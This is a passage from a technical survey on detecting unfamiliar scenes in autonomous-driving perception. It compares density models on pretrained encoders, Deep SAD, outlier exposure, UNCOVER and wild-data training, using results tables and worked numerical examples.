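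A single mean works badly if ordinary driving falls into separate groups. If narrow streets lie at (1, 0) and wide avenues at (0, 1), their mean is (0.5, 0.5). Both kinds of road then have a cosine similarity of 0.71 to the mean, while an unfamiliar frame at (1, 1) has the maximum similarity of 1.

A one-class support vector machine (SVM) draws a boundary around the training vectors instead. A function φ maps the vectors into a space with more dimensions, where the method looks for a flat surface that separates most of them from the origin by the widest possible margin. The score is

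c(x) = w·φ(f) − ρ

where w sets the direction of the surface and ρ its offset. A negative score puts the frame on the unfamiliar side. A setting ν controls how many training frames may end up on that side too. The surface is flat in the new space but can curve around groups of vectors in the original one.

A Gaussian mixture describes the training vectors as K bell-shaped clusters and scores a frame by the logarithm of its density:

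c(x) = log Σₖ πₖ N(f; μₖ, Σₖ)

Each cluster has a centre μₖ, a shape Σₖ and a share πₖ of the data. With one cluster for streets and another for avenues, the frame at (1, 1) could get a low density. Keser and colleagues chose K with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit but penalises extra parameters. The penalty matters because a single cluster in 768 dimensions has 296,064 parameters for its centre and shape, about a hundred per image in the Cityscapes training set.

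A normalising flow is a neural network g that reshapes the training vectors until they follow a standard bell curve. It must be reversible, so that the density of the original vector can be calculated from the density of the reshaped one:

c(x) = log N(g(f); 0, I) + log |det J|

J is the matrix of derivatives of g, and its determinant corrects for how much g stretches or squeezes the space. For a one-dimensional example, suppose g(f) = (f − 10)/2. A frame with f = 12 maps to 1, where the standard bell curve has a height of 0.242. Since g halves all distances, the frame's density is half that height, 0.121. A frame with f = 18 maps to 4 and has a density of only 0.00007.

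The flow in this study consists of layers that leave one half of the vector, x₁, unchanged and use it to rescale and shift the other half:

y₂ = x₂ ⊙ exp(s(x₁)) + t(x₁)

The symbol ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and two small networks compute s and t. Because x₁ is still available, subtracting t and dividing by exp(s) recovers x₂. The layers learn how some features depend on others, so a frame can get a low score for an unusual combination of features even if each feature is normal by itself.

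### Detection results

The table gives FPR95 with ID as the positive class, so each figure is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector misses. CLIP RN50x64 is the largest of CLIP's convolutional encoders.

| Unfamiliar images | SwinB, mixture | SwinB, flow | CLIP RN50x64, mixture | CLIP RN50x64, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles (Lost and Found) | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Synthetic objects | 0.58 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
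| Light synthetic fog | 0.79 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Denser synthetic fog | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Synthetic lens flare | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Synthetic rain | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Real fog | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Real night | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Real rain | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| Real snow | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Indian Driving Dataset | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

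In tests by Keser and colleagues, Grounding DINO's SwinB encoder with a flow gave the best overall results. It missed 16% of the images with real obstacles and 2% of those with synthetic objects, which a generative model painted into Cityscapes scenes. An autoencoder trained on Cityscapes missed at least 56% of the images with real obstacles, whichever score they applied to its features.

SwinB with a flow still missed 36% of the images with light fog and 35% of those with real rain. Light fog leaves most of a street clearly visible, so missing it may not matter much if the perception model still performs well. The rain result is more surprising because the same detector detected all the synthetic rain. The synthetic images show drops on the lens, while the real ones mostly show wet roads after rain.

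Keser and colleagues infer that the detectors respond more to disturbances at the sensor than to changes in the scene. The results for the two kinds of rain fit this, but some of the CLIP results don't. CLIP RN50x64 missed about half of the images with lens flare, which is a disturbance at the sensor, but only 3 to 5% of those with real snow.

The strongest evidence in the table comes from the real weather images in ACDC, a dataset that pairs each image taken in bad conditions with one of the same place in clear conditions. Keser and colleagues fitted separate monitors to the clear ACDC images, so the monitors could not succeed merely by recognising a different city. The Lost and Found test lacks this control. Its images come from different recordings than those in Cityscapes, so some of the separation may reflect differences other than the obstacles.

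### The pairing of encoder and density model

On synthetic objects, SwinB's FPR95 was 0.82 with cosine similarity, 0.85 with the one-class SVM, 0.58 with the mixture and 0.02 with the flow. Since the images and encoder were the same each time, SwinB's vectors must contain information about the added objects that has little effect on the vectors' distance from the mean. The flow may have used dependencies between features to find it, but it may also have responded to traces left by the image generator. The flow's higher error on real obstacles is consistent with either explanation.

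CLIP RN50x64 was much less sensitive to the choice of score. Its FPR95 on synthetic objects was between 0.43 and 0.54 with every score. On real obstacles, the flow was its worst option, at 0.37 against 0.23 for the mixture. On real rain, cosine similarity reached 0.17 and the one-class SVM 0.14, both better than the more elaborate density models. A smaller CLIP encoder, RN50x4, missed 7% of night images with cosine similarity but 43% with a mixture.

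Larger encoders were not consistently better either. CLIP's largest transformer, ViT-L/14, did better than RN50x64 on synthetic fog but worse on real rain when used with a mixture model. Finer detail helped with small obstacles. With a mixture model, reducing one DINO encoder's image patches from 16 to 8 pixels wide lowered the share of missed Lost and Found images from 55% to 45%.

Keser and colleagues tested 95 pairs, combining 19 encoders with five scores. (The fifth score averages the cosine similarity to every training image and usually ranks frames almost exactly as similarity to the mean does.) They identified the best pair from results on OOD data, which a developer without unfamiliar images could not do. The best pair's results are therefore a somewhat optimistic guide to how a pair chosen in advance would perform on new kinds of novelty.

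In their 2025 preprint, Keser and colleagues call the method unsupervised but set the alarm threshold with a few ID and OOD samples. The November 2025 conference version omits this step. The threshold does not affect AUROC or FPR95, but it would matter in a vehicle, because a threshold tuned on dense fog could miss light fog.

A developer could instead set the threshold from ordinary frames alone, as Richter and Roy did. SwinB processed about 16 frames a second on a data-centre graphics processor, so if 5% of ordinary frames triggered an alarm, it would raise nearly one false alarm a second on average. The alarms would probably come in runs, because neighbouring frames look alike.

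### Is the advantage due to pretraining?

Keser and colleagues conclude that pretrained features clearly outperform established OOD detectors and other kinds of features. They ran seven established detectors on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. The table gives AUROC for three of them, followed by density models on encoders with matching architectures.

| Detector | Real obstacles | Synthetic objects | Denser synthetic fog | Synthetic rain |
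|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, segmentation network | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Nearest neighbours, segmentation network | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| GradNorm, segmentation network | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50, mixture | 0.76 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| CLIP ResNet-50, mixture | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet SwinB, flow | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Grounding DINO SwinB, flow | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

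Energy, which combines a network's raw class scores into one number, performed at chance on all four datasets. Its developers designed it for classifiers, which score each image once. Combining a segmentation network's scores for every pixel into one score for the frame can hide a small obstacle. Beating detectors like Energy is therefore weak evidence for pretrained features. GradNorm, which measures how strongly the network's output would change its weights during training, did much better on weather, where it nearly matched the best pretrained encoder.

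Keser and colleagues did not quantitatively compare their monitor with detectors built to find unknown objects pixel by pixel. They argue that such detectors raise too many false alarms, and illustrate this with example images from Mask2Anomaly. For detecting a lost box on the road, measuring the monitor against these detectors would have been the more informative comparison.

Comparison with the ImageNet encoders is a fairer test of pretraining because the architecture and density model stay the same. With a ResNet-50 and a mixture model, CLIP did better than ImageNet pretraining on real obstacles and synthetic objects but clearly worse on fog and rain. With SwinB and a flow, Grounding DINO did better on all four, though by only 0.01 on rain. Broader pretraining appears to help most with unfamiliar objects, while recognising weather may need little more than ImageNet features.

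### What the Indian Driving Dataset result measures

Most encoders in the main comparison flagged almost all images from the Indian Driving Dataset, a collection of street scenes, as unfamiliar. Keser and colleagues consider this unsurprising because both the objects and the surroundings differ from those in Cityscapes. But the camera and image processing also differ. All the familiar test images came from one dataset and all the unfamiliar ones from the other, so a detector that recognised only the camera could also score perfectly.

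Vision encoders retain traces of the camera that took a photograph. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025), in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, trained simple classifiers on the features of 47 frozen encoders to identify the camera's manufacturer from nine options. They used ordinary photographs with the central 95% masked to remove most of the content. The classifiers were right more than 20% of the time for every CLIP-type encoder, and more than 30% for some, compared with 11% by chance. In a test without masking, they found the ten images whose features were closest to those of a given photograph. For one CLIP encoder, 70% of these images came from the same type of camera (smartphone or other), compared with 54% for DINOv2.

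The difference in cameras probably doesn't explain all of the separation, though. DINOv2 separated the Indian images about as well as CLIP did, despite retaining less information about the camera in that test. Segmentation networks also made more errors on the images within the Indian dataset that the monitor scored as less familiar, which a difference in camera between India and Germany cannot explain. The link between unfamiliarity and errors is weak in other systems. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, mixtures fitted to a driving model's own features predicted its map errors with an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.73.

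A clearer test would put the German camera on an Indian street and the Indian camera on a German one. Even if the monitor responded only to the street, it would raise an alarm on nearly every frame in India. These alarms would correctly indicate that the car had left its training data, but they would not distinguish a routine Indian street from one with a new hazard. *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026) examines the same problem for surveillance cameras, namely whether a detector calibrated on one scene can still separate normal from anomalous frames in another.

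The detectors also achieved near-perfect results on the obstacle images of SegmentMeIfYouCan. However, Genilotti, Stropeni and colleagues (2026) note in *AD4AD* that this collection contains only anomalous images. Without ordinary frames for comparison, the results don't show whether the detectors were responding to the obstacles or to the new streets.

### Later tests and newer encoders

Genilotti and colleagues tested eight normal-only detectors on AnoVox, a set of simulated driving scenes with objects in the vehicle's way. They kept separate features for each image patch instead of reducing the frame to one vector. Three of the detectors resemble those above: PatchCore measures the distance to the nearest stored patch, PaDiM fits a Gaussian at each position, and FastFlow uses a normalising flow. All three reached an AUROC between 0.96 and 1.00 for whole frames, even with MobileNet, a network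 small enough for onboard hardware.

A very large encoder was therefore unnecessary for this task, although the test had only 1,850 frames from ten simulated scenes. PatchCore's success also suggests that the nearest-neighbour method was not the main reason for the poor result on the segmentation network in Keser and colleagues' comparison. PatchCore identified the anomalous frames almost perfectly but was among the worst at locating the objects, with a pixel-level average precision of 0.02 to 0.09. Genilotti and colleagues attribute this to the fact that it ignores where a patch lies in the image. Its frame scores may have depended partly on something other than the objects.

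Encoders have improved since Keser and colleagues chose theirs. *DINOv3* (2025) introduces a successor to DINOv2 and compares it with two other recent encoders, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, on tasks such as segmentation, depth estimation and tracking. An encoder that does better on those tasks may not be a better monitor. DINOv2 is newer than DINO, but when each was paired with a flow, DINOv2's ViT-L/14 missed 70% of the images with denser synthetic fog, while DINO's ViT-B/8 missed 9%.

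One possible reason is that training an encoder to ignore changes in appearance also removes the information that reveals fog. Ramos and colleagues suggest that CLIP-type encoders retain more traces of image processing because their training includes few strong random alterations of the images. That would help explain why CLIP did better than DINOv2 on fog, but not why DINO also did, since DINO's training uses such alterations too.

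Other researchers have changed the score rather than the encoder. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) measures how much a new image would increase the diversity of the training features. Diversity here is roughly the number of distinct items in a set. Two identical images have a diversity of 1. Adding a third identical image leaves it at 1, while adding one with completely different features instead raises it to 1.8. The method does not need a density model and worked well on standard image classification benchmarks with only 1% of the training data. But it relies on a classifier's predicted classes, and a whole driving scene does not have an obvious class.

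Keser and colleagues propose using the text side of models such as CLIP to describe what has changed in a scene. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) similarly uses models that handle both images and text, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to identify ODD conditions in camera images without task-specific training. The models identified 73% of the conditions, which the study concludes is too few for an onboard sensor but useful for checking a route in advance.

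## What do a few labelled or borrowed anomalies add?

A few labelled or borrowed anomalies usually make a detector better at finding other anomalies, but the gain depends on which examples it learns from. Labelled anomalies come from the same kind of recording as the normal data, such as lidar scans marked as rain-affected. Borrowed ones come from elsewhere, such as objects cut out of general photo collections. With either kind, the detector may learn to recognise only its training examples and miss all other anomalies.

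### Deep SAD

Deep SAD, the method from *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection*, keeps Deep SVDD's pull of normal images towards a centre c and also pushes labelled anomalies away from it. With n unlabelled inputs xᵢ and m labelled inputs x̃ⱼ, whose labels ỹⱼ are +1 for normal and −1 for anomalous, training minimises

(1/(n+m)) Σᵢ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (β/(n+m)) Σⱼ (‖φ(x̃ⱼ; W) − c‖²)^(ỹⱼ) + (λ/2) Σₗ ‖Wˡ‖²

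The first and last terms are those of Deep SVDD, with every unlabelled input treated as normal. The middle term covers the labelled inputs and is weighted by β. An exponent of +1 leaves the squared distance unchanged, and −1 inverts it.

A labelled anomaly at a squared distance of 0.25 from the centre therefore has a loss of 1/0.25 = 4, and one at a squared distance of 4 has a loss of 0.25. For a normal image, the loss is 0.25 at the first distance and 4 at the second. Moving the anomaly from 0.25 to 4 reduces its loss by 3.75, but moving it on to 8 reduces it by only another 0.125, so training pushes it further only weakly. The anomaly can also move away from the centre in any direction, so a bear and a mattress don't have to end up near each other.

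Ruff and colleagues also tried using the negative squared distance as the loss for anomalies. This loss has no lower limit, because the network can always reduce it by moving the anomalies further from c, and training diverged. The inverse squared distance cannot fall below zero. It also discourages collapse, because mapping every image to c would give the labelled anomalies an enormous loss. With enough labelled anomalies, Ruff and colleagues no longer consider collapse a problem.

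The labels affect only training. A new image's score is still its distance from the centre, as in Deep SVDD. *Post-Anomaly Detection Inference for Deep SVDD* (2026) could therefore apply its statistical analysis of Deep SVDD's alarms to Deep SAD without changing the procedure.

### How much the labels help

Ruff and colleagues tested Deep SAD on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, treating one class as normal and the other nine as anomalies. All the labelled anomalies came from one of those nine classes, so the other eight were new to the detector in the test. The table gives the average AUROC over all 90 combinations of normal class and labelled class. The ordinary classifier learned to separate the labelled anomalies from everything else.

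| Labelled share of the training images | Deep SAD | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.609 | – |
| 1% | 0.726 | 0.556 |
| 5% | 0.779 | 0.635 |
| 10% | 0.798 | 0.677 |
| 20% | 0.819 | 0.805 |

A labelled share of 1% means about 50 labelled images beside 5,000 unlabelled ones, and these 50 raised the AUROC by 0.117. The labelled class made up a ninth of the test anomalies, so even perfect detection of that class would have raised Deep SAD's average AUROC by only about 0.04. Most of the gain must therefore have come from kinds of anomaly that were absent from its training data.

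The gains were smaller where Deep SVDD already worked well. With 1% labelled, AUROC rose from 0.928 to 0.964 on handwritten digits and from 0.892 to 0.900 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images. On Fashion-MNIST, the ordinary classifier reached only 0.768 with 5% labelled, much worse than Deep SVDD with no labels. It had learned to recognise the labelled kind of clothing and missed many of the other kinds.

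Ruff and colleagues then hid anomalies among the unlabelled images, keeping the labelled share at 5%. As the hidden share rose from 0% to 20%, Deep SAD's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.779 to 0.685, while Deep SVDD's fell from 0.609 to 0.570. Deep SAD remained clearly better but lost more. Training pulls all the hidden anomalies towards the centre but pushes away labelled anomalies of only one kind. Labels do not reliably make up for contaminated data. On Fashion-MNIST with 20% hidden anomalies, Deep SAD reached an AUROC of 0.748, while an isolation forest, a much simpler method that uses no labels, reached 0.884.

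### Rain in lidar scans

Rain absorbs, reflects and refracts laser light, which leaves a lidar scan with fewer points and more noise. Most earlier methods could measure this effect only in controlled settings, such as a chamber with simulated rain. *Lidar degradation quantification for autonomous driving in rain* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) uses Deep SAD to measure it from a moving car.

*Anomaly Detection in Lidar Data by Combining Supervised and Self-Supervised Methods* (Sartoris, 2022) describes turning each lidar scan into an image with one pixel per laser beam. Scans without rain served as normal data and rain-affected scans as anomalies. A scan's distance from the centre measures how badly rain has degraded it. Bogdoll and colleagues report that the rank correlation between this distance and rainfall reached 0.82 in simulated driving, where 1 would mean that the distance put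 every scan in exact order of rainfall.

Such a strong correlation is encouraging because the Deep SAD objective only separates anomalies from normal data and does not require heavier rain to lie further from normal data. A vehicle could also use a graded score to slow down gradually as the scans get worse. However, the correlation of 0.82 was the best result in simulation, and the detector had learned from examples of the condition it was measuring. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how Deep SAD would respond to a kind of degradation missing from its labels, such as dust.

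### Labels for rare but normal manoeuvres

A detector can also use labels to learn which rare events are normal. In *Deep Multi-Task Learning for Anomalous Driving Detection*, Sadhu, Misu and Pompili (2019) call their method semi-supervised because it uses labels for manoeuvres, though it has none for anomalies. Their data were six signals from the car's internal network, including speed, steering angle and pedal pressure, recorded over 150 hours of driving.

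An autoencoder that reconstructs short windows of these signals may give a U-turn a high error simply because it has seen few of them. U-turns made up 0.23% of the data, while driving straight ahead made up 87%. Sadhu and colleagues therefore trained one network both to reconstruct a five-second window and to predict the manoeuvres in the next three seconds. They then divided the anomaly score a, which is based on the reconstruction error, by a measure of how improbable the predicted manoeuvres s₁, …, sₙ are:

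a / (−Σᵢ log p(sᵢ))

If we use the shares above as the probabilities of a single manoeuvre, the divisor is 0.14 for driving straight ahead and 6.1 for a U-turn. A score of 10 then becomes about 70 for driving straight and 1.6 for a U-turn, so strange behaviour on a straight road stands out more than an ordinary U-turn. However, the score for a dangerous U-turn is also divided by 6.1.

Sadhu and colleagues watched the video for the 23 highest-scoring windows from each method. Six of the plain autoencoder's windows showed nothing unusual, compared with three of those from the new method using the adjusted score. These counts are too small to establish much. In a larger test, they removed U-turns from the training data and treated them as the anomaly. With the adjusted score, the highest-scoring 0.1% of windows included 61 of the 765 U-turn windows, compared with 13 without the adjustment. A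 set of ten autoencoders, one for each remaining manoeuvre, found three.

An adjustment designed to play down U-turns made them easier to find, probably because the network had never seen a U-turn and predicted a common manoeuvre instead, which made the divisor small. The detector flagged U-turns as anomalies once the labels no longer listed them as normal.

### Pasting unfamiliar objects into street scenes

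Labelled examples of anomalous road objects are scarce, so researchers often borrow objects from other image collections, a technique called outlier exposure. In *From Pixel to Mask*, Zhao, Li and Guo (2025) trace the idea to Hendrycks and colleagues, who trained networks to do their original task while giving low confidence to an auxiliary set of outliers.

For road scenes, developers usually take outliers from COCO or ADE20K, two large collections of everyday photographs with labelled objects. They choose objects outside the driving classes and fine-tune the segmentation network on them. According to Shoeb and colleagues, some methods paste cut-out objects into street scenes and others use the complete photographs. The network still learns to label ordinary pixels correctly, but a second part of the loss applies to the borrowed pixels.

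A method called Maximized Entropy trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for these pixels. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Entropy is zero when one class has all the confidence and highest when all classes have equal shares. After training, each pixel's entropy is its OOD score.

Other methods, including PEBAL and RbA, train the network to give borrowed pixels low raw scores for every class. One way to summarise the raw scores fₖ is the energy, which in its simplest form is

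E = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ)

High energy means that no class has much support. Suppose a pixel on a pasted suitcase has raw scores of 8 for road, 1 for car and 0 for pedestrian. The network is 99.9% confident that the suitcase is road, and the energy is −8.0. A training loss can penalise any borrowed pixel whose energy is below a chosen margin M:

max(0, M − E)²

With M = −2, the penalty is (−2 + 8)² = 36. If training lowers the scores to 1, 0 and 0, the energy rises to −1.6 and the penalty falls to zero. A matching penalty on ordinary pixels with high energy keeps the network from lowering its scores everywhere.

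Energy can separate cases that entropy cannot. Raw scores of 8, 8 and 8 give each class a third of the confidence, as do scores of 0, 0 and 0, so the entropy is the same, but the energies are −9.1 and −1.1. The first set shows strong support for three classes at once, as might happen at the boundary between a car and the road, while the second shows support for none. Energy also works with other sensors. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) uses it to find the lidar points that bad weather produces.

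Shoeb and colleagues measured the effect of outlier exposure on a network with a DINOv2 encoder by comparing results with and without borrowed COCO objects, using entropy as the score in both cases. FPR95 here is the share of normal pixels flagged as OOD when 95% of OOD pixels are detected.

| Test images | AUPRC without outliers | AUPRC with outliers | FPR95 without outliers | FPR95 with outliers |
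|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 0.43 | 0.82 | 4.3% | 1.0% |
| Lost and Found | 0.37 | 0.85 | 14.9% | 1.2% |

This is good evidence that the borrowed objects helped, since the type of network and the score were the same. But PixOOD, a detector that uses no outliers, also reached an AUPRC of 0.85 on Lost and Found, so borrowed objects are not the only way to get such results.

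### UNCOVER's extra class for unknown objects

Segmentation networks are often slow, so a vehicle may use an object detector instead. In *UNCOVER*, Schmarje, Sakmann and colleagues (2024) added a class for unknown objects to a fast detector. They trained it on Cityscapes or BDD100K together with images from COCO or LVIS, which has labels for many more kinds of object than COCO.

Each training image is a mosaic of four images, two of them from the outside collection. Cars and people in those two keep their usual labels, while objects outside the eight driving classes are labelled "unknown". Street scenes and holiday photographs look different, so a detector might learn to recognise the photograph's style instead of the object. Schmarje and colleagues blend each mosaic with another street scene to reduce this risk.

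They also train the detector to estimate how much of each predicted box is covered by objects of any class. The target for this estimate, called occupancy, is

t = |b ∩ (g₁ ∪ g₂ ∪ …)| / |b|

where b is the predicted box, g₁, g₂ and so on are the boxes around the labelled objects, and |·| is an area. Suppose a predicted box covers 100 pixels, of which 50 fall on one car and 30 on another. The occupancy is 0.8. The usual measure of a box's quality divides its overlap with a single object by their combined area. If each car's box also covers 100 pixels, the best value is 50/150, or 0.33, because the predicted box doesn't fit either car well. Occupancy is a more forgiving measure, which suits unknown objects because the detector has had less practice in drawing boxes around them. UNCOVER keeps a box with a low ordinary score if its occupancy is high enough, and labels it unknown.

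UNCOVER's extra class and occupancy estimate both improved detection. On a version of Lost and Found, UNCOVER's 100 highest-ranked unknown boxes per image captured 58.6% of the unknown objects. This fell to 48.1% without the extra class and to 55.8% without the occupancy estimate. Removing the occupancy estimate had a larger effect on Cityscapes, where the share of unknown objects found fell from 15.7% to 8.4% and the false positive rate on the road more than tripled.

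Even the full system missed more than four in five of the unknown objects in Cityscapes, many of which were small or partly hidden. Its main advantage is speed. UNCOVER processed about 26 images a second, while RPL, a segmentation method trained with outliers, processed about three. When both used COCO as the source of outliers, RPL found 70% of the unknown objects in Lost and Found and UNCOVER found 50%. UNCOVER detected the known classes almost as well as the object detector it was based on.

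### Generating outliers instead of collecting them

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Automotive Perception* (Nitsch, Itkina and colleagues, 2020) uses generated outliers instead of an outside collection. Its classifier identifies road users and other objects in images cropped around a single object. While the classifier trains, another network turns random numbers into artificial images that serve as the outliers.

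The generator trains against a discriminator, as ALOCC's autoencoder does, but its loss also rewards images that leave the classifier undecided. The classifier learns to label the real crops correctly and to spread its confidence evenly over the classes for the artificial ones. Its loss for a real crop x with label ℓ and an artificial image x′ is

L = −log p_ℓ(x) + KL(p(x′) ‖ u)

where u gives every class an equal share. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the classifier's shares are from equal. With four classes, shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have a divergence of 1.22, while shares of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 have one of only 0.05. For any number of classes K, the divergence is log K − H, so reducing it is the same as raising the entropy, as Maximized Entropy does for pasted objects.

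The generator is trained to produce images that look like real crops but fall between the classes. These should be more informative than random noise, which a classifier can easily tell from a car. But the generator learns only from familiar road users, so its images may not resemble real unknown objects.

After training, Nitsch and colleagues compute the average vector of raw scores for each class. A new object's score is the cosine similarity between its own vector and the average for its predicted class. They tested the method with objects from the driving datasets KITTI and nuScenes as the familiar (ID) data and photographs from ImageNet as the unfamiliar (OOD) data. The table lists the AUPRC first with ID as the positive class, then with OOD as the positive class.

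| Training | Score | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Softmax confidence | 0.62 / 0.86 | 0.65 / 0.82 |
| Ordinary | Cosine similarity | 0.81 / 0.80 | 0.89 / 0.83 |
| With generated outliers | Softmax confidence | 0.79 / 0.95 | 0.75 / 0.91 |
| With generated outliers | Cosine similarity | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.88 |

The generated outliers improved every figure with every score. On nuScenes, though, they raised the first figure for cosine similarity by only 0.03, while switching from softmax confidence to cosine similarity under ordinary training raised it by 0.24. Much of the method's success therefore came from the choice of score. Softmax confidence with generated outliers was still the best combination when OOD was the positive class. Nitsch and colleagues suggest this is because some ImageNet photographs show familiar objects, such as cars, which the test counts as unfamiliar.

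ImageNet is also a fairly easy test in one respect, because its photographs differ from street-scene crops in more than the object shown. A few examples from the road were closer to the intended use. The cosine score flagged a horse-drawn carriage in Vienna that softmax confidence missed, and both scores flagged a beer bike, a pedal-powered bar seen in some German cities.

### Dependence on the choice of outliers

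The main objection to outlier exposure is that a detector may learn the supplied outliers and miss new objects. Shoeb and colleagues raise this concern and add that different methods use different outliers, which makes it hard to tell how much of a result is due to the method. When outliers are pasted into training images, the detector may also learn traces of the pasting, such as a sharp edge around the object. Shoeb and colleagues left Fishyscapes Static out of their comparison for this reason. This test set contains Cityscapes images with animals and household items pasted in, much as in outlier exposure, so a detector could do well on it by recognising pasted objects and still miss a real obstacle.

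The usual reply is that outliers generalise if they are varied enough. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, labels from a single class already improved the detection of other classes. Ruff and colleagues also varied the number of labelled classes while keeping the total number of labels the same, with 10% hidden anomalies. AUROC rose from 0.718 with one labelled class to 0.804 with five. This gain may not reflect better generalisation, because with five classes labelled, the detector had already seen five of the nine kinds of anomaly in the test. The four additional classes could account for the whole gain if the AUROC for each rose by about 0.19.

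Le and colleagues found that, when anomalies came from several classes, Deep SAD did worse than Ruff and colleagues had originally reported. They compared their own results with the published figures, so other differences between the two set-ups may explain the drop.

UNCOVER provides a more direct test on road scenes. Schmarje and colleagues trained it on Cityscapes with either COCO or LVIS as the source of outliers. The table gives the share of unknown objects it found.

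| Test images | COCO outliers | LVIS outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 15.6% | 15.7% |
| Lost and Found | 49.7% | 58.6% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 82.2% | 77.8% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 100% | 93.8% |

Schmarje and colleagues recommend LVIS because its objects are more diverse. LVIS did better on Lost and Found, where it helped the detector find about 16 more of the 181 objects, but COCO did better on the two SegmentMeIfYouCan sets. Those two sets are very small. The published percentages fit totals of 45 obstacles and 16 anomalies, so COCO's lead is two objects in one set and one in the other.

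LVIS uses COCO's photographs but labels more than a thousand kinds of object in them, compared with COCO's 80. The comparison therefore mainly tests the effect of the labels. Unlabelled objects count as background during training, so a detector trained on COCO may learn to ignore small objects that LVIS labels. This would fit the gain on Lost and Found, where many of the hazards are small.

Variety may also matter less than relevance. Many objects in COCO, such as those in its "accessory" category, rarely affect traffic, and Schmarje and colleagues propose prioritising objects that are likely to appear on a road but hard to record there. Existing test sets may be too narrow to show whether this works. The version of Lost and Found that Shoeb and colleagues used has seven categories of obstacle, and the SegmentMeIfYouCan obstacle set has 31 obstacles. Outliers that happened to resemble these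 few objects would seem more useful in tests than they would be on the road.

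## How can unlabelled recordings that mix familiar and unfamiliar scenes train a detector?

Unlabelled recordings can train a detector because, ideally, they differ from the labelled training data only in the unfamiliar scenes they contain. A detector trained to accept nearly all the labelled data and reject as much of the unlabelled data as possible should therefore learn to reject mostly unfamiliar scenes. These recordings, called wild data, are inexpensive to collect for a company whose cars already drive every day. They also contain the unfamiliar scenes those cars actually encounter, which objects taken from photo collections may not resemble. The main difficulty is that unfamiliar scenes are rare on most roads, and the rarer they are, the less a detector can learn from them.

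### Comparing wild data with familiar data

Wild data follow the mixture

P_wild = (1 − π) P_in + π P_out

This is the earlier mixture formula, written with P_in for familiar (ID) inputs, P_out for unfamiliar (OOD) inputs, and π instead of η for the unfamiliar share. Statisticians call it the Huber contamination model.

In *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) studied detectors that learn from normal data and unlabelled data that may include novelties. In *Novelty detection*, Scott and Blanchard (2009) had already argued that unlabelled data allow detectors to be optimal whatever the novelties look like, which training on normal data alone cannot guarantee.

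For example, suppose that a low sun appears in 1% of the labelled frames and a grey patch on the road in 5%. A detector trained on these frames alone treats the low sun as more suspicious because it is rarer. In the wild data, a low sun again appears in 1% of frames but grey patches appear in 9%, because some of them are lost pallets. The comparison reveals that the grey patches deserve more suspicion. Dividing the mixture formula by P_in gives the general rule:

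P_wild / P_in = (1 − π) + π (P_out / P_in)

An input that is unusually common in the wild data is therefore also unusually common among unfamiliar inputs. Ranking inputs by either ratio gives the same order, so ranking them does not require knowing π.

### Why rejecting wild data finds unfamiliar data

Estimating these ratios directly is hard for images, but a detector can use the same idea through the shares of data it accepts as familiar. If it accepts a share a_in of ID data and a_out of OOD data, it accepts

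a_wild = (1 − π) a_in + π a_out

of the wild data. Rearranging gives

a_out = (a_wild − (1 − π) a_in) / π

If the share of familiar inputs a detector accepts (a_in) is held fixed, the share of unfamiliar inputs it accepts (a_out) rises and falls with the share of unlabelled "wild" inputs it accepts (a_wild). Among detectors with the same a_in, the one that accepts the fewest wild inputs therefore also accepts the fewest unfamiliar ones.

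Suppose that π is 0.1 and a detector accepts 95% of ID data and 86.5% of wild data. Out of 1,000 wild frames, 900 are familiar, and the detector accepts 855 of them. It accepts 865 frames in total, so it must accept 10 of the 100 unfamiliar ones, which makes a_out 0.10. A second detector that also accepts 95% of ID data but 88.5% of wild data must accept 30 of the 100 unfamiliar frames. A developer can therefore tell, without any OOD labels, that the first detector is better.

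Calculating how much better it is does require π. If the developer wrongly assumed that π was 0.2, they would calculate an a_out of 0.525 for the first detector.

Without the condition on ID data, a detector could minimise a_wild by rejecting everything. In practice, the condition requires the detector to accept a minimum share of ID data, such as 95%. Rejecting familiar frames also lowers a_wild, so training tends to produce a detector that rejects the full 5% of ID data allowed. The proof assumes that at least one best detector rejects exactly that share.

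### The cost of rare novelty

Dividing by π magnifies small errors. An error of 0.0001 in a_wild shifts the estimate of a_out by 0.001 when π = 0.1, but by 0.10 when π = 0.001, where one frame in a thousand is unfamiliar. At that rate, a detector that misses 10% of the unfamiliar frames and one that misses 20% differ by one accepted frame in every 10,000. An error in a_in has about the same effect, because the formula multiplies it by (1 − π)/π, which is 999 here.

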